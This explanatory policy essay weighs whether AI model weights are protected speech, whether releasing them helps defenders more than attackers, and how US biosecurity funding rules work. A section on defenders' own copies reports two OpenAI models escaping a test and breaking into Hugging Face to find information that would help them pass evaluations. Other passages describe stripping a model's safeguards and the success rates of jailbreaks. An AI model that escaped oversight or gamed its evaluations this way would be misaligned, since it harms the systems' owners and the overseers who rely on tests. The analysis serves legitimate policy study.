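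Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission for both. A district court held that the paper and the source code were speech, and thought object code might be too. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, by two votes to one, but its ruling covered only source code. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations.

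This is the ruling people usually have in mind when they say code is speech. But the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, withdrew the ruling and never replaced it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that the opinion has no legal force, though other judges still cite it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but that an electronic copy might need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that courts should consider what the code does when judging a restriction, and that national security can outweigh the right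 to publish. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would actually reduce them. Officials had just relaxed the rules, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the restrictions were lawful.

| Case | Was the code speech? | Did the restriction survive? | Whom does the ruling bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karn | The appeals court did not decide | Yes, at trial | Nobody beyond the parties |
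| Bernstein | Yes, for source code | No | Nobody, because the court withdrew it |
| Junger | Yes, for source code | The appeals court did not decide | Federal courts in four states |

Like much writing on AI, *The Open Weight Paradox* cites "longstanding First Amendment protections for code as speech" as a barrier to restricting weights. Code has some protection, but judges have often let restrictions stand. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, and still upheld an order against posting it. Mark and Scher also cite the case of an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear reactor software. He argued that code was speech, but an Arizona judge refused to throw out the charges. Rozenshtein's summary of *Bernstein* is more accurate than the slogan "code is speech": something can be speech even though it is code, but whether a particular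 rule restricts that speech is a separate question.

### Are weights speech?

The simplest argument for protecting weights is that they are a kind of code. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power over publishing and using open models. But it also compares weights to object code, which may weaken its argument, because the Ninth Circuit judges who held that Bernstein's source code was protected speech declined to say the same of object code.

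A better argument rests on the developer's editorial choices. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that a company exercises editorial control when it selects training data, sets a model's aims and designs its guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court indicated that social media companies make protected editorial choices when they decide which posts to show. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, builds on the same case. Barthold also argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas and judge them for themselves, whatever the source. If so, that right could cover a model's output even though the model has no rights of its own.

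Rozenshtein argues instead that weights work as instructions to a machine. He prints a few lines of source code beside a list of weights. Anyone who knows a little programming can follow the code, but even an expert learns nothing from reading the weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024) adds that an automated training process, not a human, produces the weights.

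Researchers can still learn something about how models work by studying the weights with computers. Rozenshtein responds with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If it did, the First Amendment would protect almost any object, since every object conveys information about itself.

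The padlock example answers the claim about learning from weights, but a file can be speech even if nobody can read it. Nobody can read the numbers in a music file, yet a ban on posting a song would plainly restrict speech. A song file differs from weights because someone intended listeners to hear that particular song. Lawfare makes this distinction using ChatGPT, which can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm although OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about them. Similarly, a developer who publishes weights mostly does not know what the model will tell people.

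Barthold's editorial argument is less vulnerable to this objection, since an editor need not write every article. But it is weaker for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because anyone who downloads the weights can undo the developer's choices about guardrails, and the answers may then reflect somebody else's decisions.

Rozenshtein allows exceptions. A government that blocked access to weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as it could not ban the sale of a video game. He thought this seldom mattered because most people use hosted models. That argument is weaker since the June 2026 order to Anthropic, which took two hosted models offline. Some users, such as hospitals with private records, also need the weights themselves. Rozenshtein accepts that someone might post weights to protest AI regulation, but he thinks the government could still restrict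 them for an important reason unrelated to the message.

Courts may well settle on a compromise. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, but that the First Amendment still gives some protection to tools people use to speak and listen, such as loudspeakers. Treating weights as one of these tools seems the most natural approach. The government could then regulate dangerous models, but it would have to give judges a good reason.

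Vagle recommends building free-speech safeguards into any licensing scheme without waiting for courts to decide. Mark and Scher likewise advise lawmakers to assume strong protection. The safeguards would hold the government to deadlines and a burden of proof that, if Rozenshtein is right, the Constitution does not require. They would make regulation somewhat slower and less convenient, but without them a court could strike down the whole scheme. They would also address Anthropic's complaint that officials had acted without a clear legal process.

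### Testing a licence for powerful weights

Suppose Congress requires anyone in the United States to get a licence before posting the weights of certain models. The rule covers a model if, with its safeguards removed, it scores above a set threshold on government tests of how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. The outcome of a lawsuit challenging the rule would depend largely on how the court classified it.

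| How the court sees the rule | What the government must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It regulates a product, not speech | A rational reason | The rule stands |
| It regulates what a model can do, and affects speech only incidentally | An important interest, real harms and a rule that fits them | The rule probably stands if the evidence is good |
| It regulates what a model may say | A compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule | Uncertain |
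| It bans publication of particular material | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage | The rule probably falls |

The government would argue that the rule concerns what the model enables people to do. Its case would be stronger because the developer could still publish a paper, release the training code and offer a hosted version. The developer would answer that the rule depends on content, because a language model fails the test by writing certain words. Mark and Scher think a court might agree, since tests for biological danger probably have to examine text.

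Even then the government could win, as it did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think this precedent could support a rule about biological weapons, but they also think some judges would find the fear of losing control of an AI system too abstract. The precedent is not a close match, though, because it concerned help for named groups, whereas a developer who posts weights offers them to everybody.

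The government would struggle to show in court that its rule reduced the danger if a foreign company, such as one in China, had already published an equally capable model. Officials would therefore have to raise the rule's threshold as the best available open model improved.

The safest procedure would follow Freedman. The agency might have 30 days to test a model, and would then have to grant the licence or ask a judge to block the release. It would have to prove that the model exceeded the threshold, and the judge would have to decide quickly. Thirty days is little time to test a model, but developers could submit their models early. The justices made the same point about films in Freedman, noting that cinemas schedule them well in advance.

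Missing the deadline would be more serious than it was for films. If an overworked agency ran out of time and the developer could then publish, nobody could reverse the release. If the developer had to keep waiting, the scheme would resemble the Maryland one that the Court struck down. The government would need enough expert testers to meet the deadline.

Lawfare gives examples of rules that would probably fail in court, such as one under which officials reject every application unread or deliberately set standards nobody can meet. But a genuine safety test could be lawful even if no current model passed it. Judges would have to distinguish a genuine but demanding test from a disguised ban, so the agency should publish its tests and reasons wherever it safely can.

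### Outside the United States

The First Amendment restricts only American governments. According to Mark and Scher, it also protects only speakers within US jurisdiction, so Moonshot could not use it against an order from Beijing. Americans who wanted to download Moonshot's weights would have a better claim, because the Supreme Court has protected the right to receive even foreign propaganda.

Other countries apply their own laws, as the Netherlands did to Fouchier's flu paper. But if the publishers won in an American court, people almost anywhere could download what they posted. A ruling against them would not stop developers in other countries from publishing.

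### The case that would settle it

In June 2026 Dean Ball, who was OpenAI's head of strategy by July, asked which facts would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, and who outside the AI companies could sue (quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*). Previous cases suggest an answer, mainly because so many of them, including *The Progressive*'s, Junger's and the challenge to the June order, never reached an appeals court ruling on whether the restriction was lawful.

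In a useful test case, an American developer would apply for a licence to post weights and be refused on the basis of published test results. The developer would still offer a hosted version, so the judges could not avoid the question by ruling on access to the model in general. No equally capable open model would exist, and the government would need to keep its rule in place until the appeals ended.

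The choice of plaintiff would matter too. A university researcher sharing weights for colleagues to study would have a more sympathetic claim, but might win only a narrow ruling about academic work, as Bernstein briefly did. A company publishing a general-purpose model would raise the question that affects most releases. Only the Supreme Court could settle that question nationwide, and it would be more likely to take the case if two appeals courts had already disagreed.

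## Does release help defenders more than attackers?

A judge reviewing a licence for model weights would want evidence that releasing them does real harm. The benefits of release matter too, because people who protect hospitals and computer networks can download a model as easily as criminals can. The balance between attack and defence is quite different for software than for disease, but arguments about open weights often apply evidence from one to the other.

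### What a release adds

Marginal risk depends on what assessors compare a model with. Tse and colleagues point out that a release adds little risk if the model only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. They also find that most evaluations still don't systematically compare the release with existing tools and models.

The marginal risk can be negative. Suppose criminals break into 40 companies a year with existing tools. A new open model would let them break into 60, but it would also help companies fix enough security holes to prevent 25 of those break-ins. The release would then cut the yearly total from 40 to 35. But if the fixes take a year, companies would suffer 60 break-ins that year and benefit only afterwards.

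Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If ten developers, one after another, each publish a model that raises expected harm by 5 percent, every developer can truthfully say that it added little, yet expected harm has risen by 63 percent.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), ask when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. They argue that it depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible, and partly on whether attackers would have discovered the same thing anyway, in which case secrecy mostly keeps defenders ignorant.

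Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers have borrowed too much from computer security, where publishing a flaw often favours defence. A programmer who learns of a flaw can usually fix it, and the software's maker can send the fix to millions of machines whose owners never need to understand it. Publication works well there if the fix reaches most users before attackers do and more people use the knowledge for repairs than for break-ins. Other fields may not meet those conditions.

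### Encryption and Inman's second thoughts

Cryptography is an unusually favourable case for release because a cipher is itself a defence. The NSA mainly feared losing its own ability to read other people's messages.

When Bobby Inman took over the NSA in 1977, he couldn't see why academics cared so much about codes. He told Stanford Magazine that apart from governments, the only early buyers of encryption had been drug dealers. He went to California to ask, and learned that researchers expected businesses to need protection for their computers, a problem the NSA had not yet noticed.

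The agency nevertheless tried to keep civilian encryption weak enough to break. According to declassified documents described in Stanford Magazine, the agency asked IBM to shorten the key of the future Data Encryption Standard from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56. Each cut of eight bits makes a key 256 times easier to guess. Inman now says the agency wanted a cipher that would protect companies from competitors but not from a country determined to break it.

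Foreigners took up encryption much more slowly than he had expected, so the NSA lost less intelligence than it had projected. He recalled that "there was no demand" outside governments, even when good systems became available. Hellman added that people who did use strong encryption often made mistakes that left their messages easy to read.

Asked in 2014 whether he would make the same decisions again, Inman said he would instead have wanted to know how quickly the researchers could make encryption available to protect companies' secrets as well as the government's. He cited the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter jet's design as an example of how weak civilian security can harm the country.

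This is a big change of mind for someone who had wanted a law to restrict cryptographic research. But the slow uptake of encryption is weak evidence that restraint was unnecessary, because export controls probably helped slow it. Publication also protected few people at first, since most got encryption only when companies built it into ordinary software, years after Diffie and Hellman published the idea.

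Publishing attacks on encryption has also helped defenders, at least when a fix was ready. After the disclosure of the FREAK attack, most of the vulnerable websites that browsers trusted were safe within about a week.

Hellman has doubts about his own part in the dispute, although he turned out to be largely right. He told Stanford Magazine that at the time he had listened to his ego and thought about the influence he could have instead of what was right. He would still have done most of what he did, but he worries that he would have reasoned the same way about something as bad as nuclear weapons. A developer deciding whether to publish a model faces the same temptation, and often has a financial interest too.

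### Did the flu papers help?

Supporters of the H5N1 papers hoped that health officials could watch for the published mutations in wild viruses and that vaccine makers could prepare for the most worrying strains. Yoshihiro Kawaoka argued that the viruses then circulating needed very few changes in a key protein before they could spread through the air between ferrets (Butler and Ledford, *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*). A country that found some of those changes in its poultry would have a reason to act early.

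For the papers to help in this way, someone has to collect a sample, sequence it promptly, recognise the mutation and then do something they would not otherwise have done. The NSABB's dissenters and Thomas Inglesby doubted that this would work in practice.

There is much better evidence that people promised these benefits than that they occurred. Laboratories can check new samples against lists of known mutations, but that alone doesn't show that anyone was safer. Convincing evidence would be an outbreak that officials contained sooner, or a vaccine they prepared earlier, because of these two papers. No assessment seems to have established either, so the benefits remain plausible but unproven.

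The harms are just as hard to establish. Nobody is publicly known to have used the papers in an attack, but that is weak evidence about the risk of an accidental release. According to Butler and Ledford, the board had also feared that publication would increase that risk by drawing more laboratories into working on such viruses.

The molecular biologist Richard Ebright thought the government should never have funded the experiments, but by March 2012 he also thought secrecy was futile. Much of the information was already public, and he expected the rest to leak. If he was right, formal publication added little risk, but also less benefit than its supporters claimed, because flu experts would have seen the leaked version too.

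### OpenAI's worst-case test

People can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so developers who test only the published version learn little about what a determined person could do with it. OpenAI therefore tested how dangerous it could make gpt-oss before releasing the model in August 2025.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary with technical skill and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They altered the larger gpt-oss model so that it almost never refused a request, then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at breaking into computers. OpenAI did not release either version.

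In biology, the altered model did well on written questions but remained far worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four tests and scored lower on the other three. On four more tests run by SecureBio, a non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3. It scored three to five points higher than the open Chinese model DeepSeek R1 when both could browse the web.

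Extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The altered model still did worse than o3 on competition puzzles, and no model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the altered model fell short of the company's "High" level of danger, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

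Testing an altered model is a much better method than counting how often the published one refuses. But OpenAI built the model, chose how to alter it and judged the results, although outside groups designed or helped design many of the tests. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that a better-prepared adversary might elicit more capability from the model. On the other hand, they did not give rival open models the same dangerous training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

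Most of the biology tests were also harmless substitutes for steps in making a weapon. They measured answers on a screen, and nobody attempted the laboratory work. Because marginal risks can add up, Wallace and colleagues want assessors to consider a model's total risk as well as the risk it adds.

### Newer models

The reassuring cyber result from the gpt-oss tests was soon out of date, and it is no longer safe to assume that open models can't carry out a long attack. In AISI's simulated network attack, Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32, then stalled. OpenAI used different simulations, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

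AISI warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other abilities, and there is less public evidence on biology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. This was a reasonable response for hosted models, but users could remove the safeguards from an equally capable open model.

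The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates 23 percent of the best-performing specialised biological tools, such as programs that design proteins, as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 percent are fully open source. Only 3 percent of 375 tools have any safeguards. The misuse ratings reflect what someone might do with the tools, not harm that has occurred, and many of the tools are of little use without training in biology.

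Hosted models are not secure either. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts, so comparing an open model with a perfectly guarded hosted one would exaggerate the risk of release. But a company can notice ten suspicious attempts and close the account, whereas someone with a private copy can keep trying.

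### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could instead try to build a model that never learns the dangerous material. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss, cutting several sets of biology training data by about half, but saw no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Deep Ignorance*, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents that might teach dangerous biology. Their stricter filter searched for warning words and removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. A milder version used a second program late in training to keep harmless documents that contained those words. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

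The filtered models did much worse than the others on the target subjects and equally well on unrelated ones. They also resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant biology text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training a model on the material, have usually failed after less than a tenth as much retraining.

One sample question from the test is about which mutations appeared when H5N1 spread through the air in a mammal. The NSABB once tried to keep that kind of detail from being published. Filtering training data is therefore the closest thing yet to redacting a model, although it has to happen before training and anyone can still find the original papers.

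The method's main weakness is that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Adding another safeguard helped, but no defence worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the missing documents.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that the amount of retraining their models withstood is not very large. Anyone able to start retraining a model could continue at little extra cost. They think the shortage of good training data may be a bigger obstacle, since a fairly harmless research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

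The models were also small and less capable than others of their size, and the tests used multiple-choice questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers filtering promising but warns that it is expensive and prone to error on the enormous, multilingual datasets that leading developers use. A well-filtered model would presumably also be less useful to some vaccine researchers. But if filtering works for larger models, a developer could publish one that helps with software security and ordinary science without teaching the most dangerous biology.

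### When defenders need their own copy

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed why defenders may want the weights themselves. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke in after escaping from a test. OpenAI said the models were looking for information that would help them pass its evaluations.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. After hosted models blocked the work, staff used GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers to help reconstruct the attack, identify the passwords and keys involved, and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours instead of the usual days, and none of the sensitive data left the company.

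Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model tested and ready before an attack. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Developers of hosted models could exempt vetted security teams from some safeguards, but a team dealing with a weekend break-in can't wait long for approval, and it may not want to send stolen passwords to another company. Releasing the weights solves both problems by letting the team run a private copy, but it also gives attackers a model that nobody can switch off.

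The incident doesn't show which side gains more overall. Withholding open weights would not have stopped these intruders, because they were closed models. But OpenAI could identify its own models and help investigate. If a stranger had used a private copy of an open model, Hugging Face might never have learned who was responsible. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) describes the attack as apparently one of the first real attacks by autonomous AI, so there are few others to compare it with.

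Z.AI tried to give defenders a head start with its next model, GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, it let vetted security partners examine the model first, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write that account, which does not include the number of flaws the partners fixed before the weights were public.

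### Export rules and biological testing

People who defend against biological weapons need expert help to test AI models, and American export rules can hinder this. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that under the deemed-export rules, a company may need a licence before it shows certain test results to a foreign biologist in its own office. A licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish testing within weeks, so a company that needs one can delay the model, use only American experts or risk breaking the law.

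The Commerce Department requires no licence for some of this information if the expert comes from one of 43 countries, including most Western allies. The State Department's much stricter rules on military biological agents require permission for almost any foreigner. The exemption for published information usually doesn't cover confidential test results, a problem the two flu teams had also run into.

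OpenAI complained to the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the rules may also encourage testing, because a developer could be responsible if its public model gave controlled information to a foreigner. They propose clearer guidance, faster decisions and a narrow exemption for approved organisations that screen their staff and keep records.

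They don't identify a dangerous model that escaped notice because of a licence delay, so it is hard to know how much harm the rules have done. Their proposal is still sensible. Showing test results to a vetted Canadian biologist is very different from publishing weights, and a government could make it easier to share results while restricting the release of weights.

### Why software and disease differ

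Defenders can often fix software before anyone attacks it. They can prepare for a pandemic too, but they usually can't finish a vaccine for a new pathogen until they have identified it.

| | Flaw in software | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Can defenders fix the weakness? | Usually, by changing the code | Only if a vaccine, drug or other protection works |
| When can they start? | As soon as they find the flaw | Partly in advance, but mostly after the first cases |
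| How quickly does the fix spread? | Hours for some systems, years for others | Usually months or years |
| What happens if a few people lack it? | Attackers can still reach their machines | The disease can keep spreading |

A model that speeds up both sides equally may still make a pandemic more likely. Suppose it halves the time needed to produce a vaccine, so that people are exposed to an engineered disease for six months instead of twelve. If harm is proportional to exposure, each attack does half as much damage. But if the model also triples the number of attacks, total harm rises by half. The real numbers are unknown, and an epidemic can grow much faster than in this simple calculation.

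Better air filtration, protective equipment and screening of DNA orders would help against many pathogens and don't have to wait for a new vaccine. A society that had these in place could safely tolerate more capable open models. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend basing the threshold for release partly on how well a society can withstand the harm.

### Measurements that would settle it

For cyber risk, researchers could track security flaws found after the release of a capable open model. For each one, they would record when a fix appeared, when most users had installed it and when the first attack occurred. If attacks increasingly came before the fixes, release would probably be helping attackers more. They would also need to compare these flaws with similar ones from before the release, since hosted models and ordinary tools keep improving too.

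A controlled contest would give clearer evidence of cause and effect. Teams would attack and defend copies of the same company network, first without AI, then with hosted models and finally with an open model whose safeguards had been removed. The network would need alert human defenders, which AISI's simulations lacked. Release would favour defence if attackers succeeded less often when both sides had the open model than when both had only hosted models.

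For biology, the most useful experiment would test what people can do in a laboratory. Researchers could randomly assign novices to use internet searches, a hosted model with its safeguards on, or an open model with its safeguards removed. The novices would work under supervision on harmless tasks that require similar skills to the dangerous ones. If the group with the open model did no better than the others, the model's marginal risk would probably be small. A fourth group, using an open model trained on filtered data, would show whether filtering makes a practical difference.

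Governments would also have to measure how much open models help defenders, for instance by running drills with a harmless substitute for a new pathogen. They could count the days until laboratories had a working test, a factory had made the first vaccine doses, and most people could have received a dose. Repeating the drill with an open model would show whether it saved time. If the model made novices much more capable but shortened the vaccine schedule by only a few days, there would be a strong case for withholding its weights.

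## Is it too late once the result exists? Funding rules for gain-of-function research

Testing what people can do with a model requires a finished model, and by then its developer has paid for it and wants to use it. The NSABB was in a similar position in 2011, when it first saw the H5N1 papers after the experiments were over. Since then, the US government has tried to review such research earlier, mainly by attaching conditions to its grants.

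### The case for reviewing earlier

Withholding a paper does not prevent the virus from escaping from the laboratory. Other scientists may also know the main result already. A diagram of a typical project in *Dual Use Research of Concern*, Patterson's (2012) presentation to NIH advisers, shows researchers discussing their work at seminars and on conference posters before they publish it. By the time they have a manuscript, they have often spent years on the work and want credit for it.

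An early reviewer also has more choices. Someone reading a grant proposal can ask for a safer laboratory or a different experiment, whereas the NSABB could only recommend how much to publish. The board itself made this argument in a March 2012 statement that the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reprint. It wanted officials to identify and manage risks early in the research, well before a manuscript was ready.

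Reviewing research before funding it is difficult because a proposal can't describe a result nobody has yet. The National Science Foundation funded the work that led to RSA without anyone noticing a threat. The flu experiments were more predictable, because both teams were studying whether H5N1 could spread between mammals. Even so, an early review might have approved them, since the NIH's own panel had asked for such research in 2006.

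### From a list of 15 agents to a pause

The government issued its first policy on March 29, 2012, the day before the NSABB reversed its advice on the flu papers. It required federal agencies to check the research they paid for in three steps:

1. Does the project use any of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as highly pathogenic bird flu or Ebola virus?
2. Could it have any of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment?
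3. Could someone directly misuse the results to cause widespread harm?

If the answer to all three was yes, the agency and the researchers had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk. If no plan was good enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop paying for it. Patterson admitted that the third step was more of a "judgment call" than the decisions officials make about research on animals or human subjects, and that biologists were not trained to make it.

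Few projects met all the criteria. *US issues new rules for university germ research* (Neergaard, 2014) reported that by September 2014 officials had checked a few hundred projects involving the listed agents and found a handful that needed special attention. That month the government also made universities assess their scientists' work and report any concerns, or risk losing federal money. A biosafety manager at the University of Wisconsin–Madison pointed out that the list left out the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) had reported the year before that some supporters of tougher oversight were unhappy with the government's funding requirements.

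These rules left open whether some experiments should happen at all. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air between mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects at first, but the NIH later exempted 10 of them. A broad pause was quick to impose, but officials then had to decide case by case which projects they had not meant to stop.

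### The 2017 framework

The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS published a framework for deciding which experiments to fund. Klotz and Koblentz, two arms control specialists, thought its principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

Under the framework, agencies had to send HHS any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This is roughly a germ that could spread widely and cause severe disease even before researchers made it more dangerous. HHS is known to have reviewed only three projects in the first five years. It approved two, which continued Kawaoka's and Fouchier's work on bird flu.

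Three reviews could mean that such experiments are rare or that agencies failed to refer them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could not rule out the second explanation. It concluded that the framework "allows for subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, published in January 2023, made three recommendations, including that HHS define "reasonably anticipated". HHS agreed with one and took no position on the other two. A later GAO report urged HHS to publish key information about its risk reviews, and HHS again took no position.

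Covid exposed another gap, because the virus kills a small share of the people it infects but spreads so easily that it killed millions. The NSABB therefore drafted a proposal to review work on less lethal pathogens too, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2022). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, said the draft made important advances but left many problems unaddressed.

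### A policy overtaken by an executive order

In May 2024 the White House replaced both the dual-use policy and the 2017 framework. The new rules would have sent more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). They did not directly regulate privately funded research, but Zimmer and Mueller (2024) explain that any institution receiving federal money for life sciences was supposed to apply similar oversight to its privately funded work.

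An opinion article summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health called these the clearest rules in the world for such research. But it argued that Congress should regulate all such experiments, whoever paid for them, and that there should be rules for AI tools that could help design dangerous microbes.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump directed officials by executive order to replace it and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Nobody can tell how many projects the 2024 policy would have covered.

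The replacement took almost 15 months. In September 2025, Reason (2025) noted that officials had missed the order's deadlines and that the NIH still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses. The NIH had suspended some projects by then. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, officials paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. They also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is odd that it made up about half of a list meant to prevent pandemics.

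### The ban of July 2026

The United States Government (2026) finally published the new policy on July 28, 2026. It forbids federal funding for research that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Agencies can still fund a project with a smaller chance of such an outcome, but only after an independent review. The seven outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy, which required only a review and covered only 15 agents. The new policy can ban funding for work on any biological agent.

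Researchers must state in writing whether a proposed project is dangerous gain-of-function research or might become so. If it might, they and a university committee must assess the risks and plan how to avoid the forbidden outcomes. A single independent body then reviews the project, normally within 90 days, and advises the funding agency. If an experiment unexpectedly produces something that may be forbidden, the researchers must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

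The 24-hour rule partly deals with results that nobody predicted, but it relies on scientists to report something that could end their own project. Hiding such a result is also risky, because an institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless. These audits improve on the 2017 framework, because GAO's main worry about it was the proposals that nobody referred for review.

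Little of this has been tested yet. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, kept the projects the agency had flagged in 2025 on hold until it had detailed guidance and the review body existed. The deadlines for those steps fell in October and November, and universities have until January 2027 to set up their committees. The review body must report yearly, so outsiders probably won't see its first figures until 2027.

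| Measure | What it covered | Known reach | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policy, 2012 | 15 agents and seven effects | A few hundred projects checked by 2014 | A handful needed special attention |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Some work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | 21 projects | The NIH exempted 10 |
| Framework, 2017 | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Three projects reviewed in about five years | HHS approved two bird flu projects |
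| Policy of 2024 | A wider range of pathogens and experiments | Unknown | An executive order overtook it |
| Executive order, 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function research" | 40 projects paused | Still paused when the 2026 policy came out |
| Policy of 2026 | Seven outcomes, for any biological agent | No figures yet | Federal funding banned; borderline projects need review |

### Complaints from both sides

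Many microbiologists think the new policy goes too far. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather spend money on safe facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, suspects the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

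Lipsitch, who wants strict controls, complained instead to the same reporters that officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The text supports his concern. It bans dangerous research outright, but a footnote calls for weighing the harm against possible medical benefits, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same proposal.

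All these rules also have limited power over research that the federal government doesn't fund. A university with federal life sciences money must now report risky privately funded projects every year. The government only "strongly" encourages a company without such money to follow similar procedures, though refusing may count against the company if it later applies for funding. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law. A foreign laboratory with its own money could still continue.

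Supporters of funding rules can reply that they should expect few reviews. Patterson argued in 2012 that someone could conceivably misuse almost any biology, and that the goal was to find the small part that most needed attention. Some scientists may also drop a dangerous idea because they know reviewers will object, and those decisions never appear in the figures. That is plausible, but Gronvall worries that scientists will drop useful ideas for the same reason. The number of reviews can't show which happens more often.

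### The matching moment for an AI model

A government could review an AI model before training, before the company's own staff use it, or before release.

| Moment | Closest step in biology | What reviewers can know | What they can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Grant proposal | The model's planned size, data and purpose | The creation of the model |
| Before internal use | First laboratory result | Early test results | Some accidents and misuse inside the company |
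| Before release | Manuscript | Fuller tests and experience from internal use | Public access to the weights |

Reviewing before training would prevent the most harm, but the result is even harder to predict from a training plan than from a proposal for a flu experiment. A company could instead test the model during training and stop if the model crossed a threshold, much as the 2026 policy requires of biologists.

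A review before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, because one of the OpenAI models involved was unreleased. Even a review before internal use might have been too late, since the models escaped during a test. For accidents of this kind, the important check is on the security of the test.

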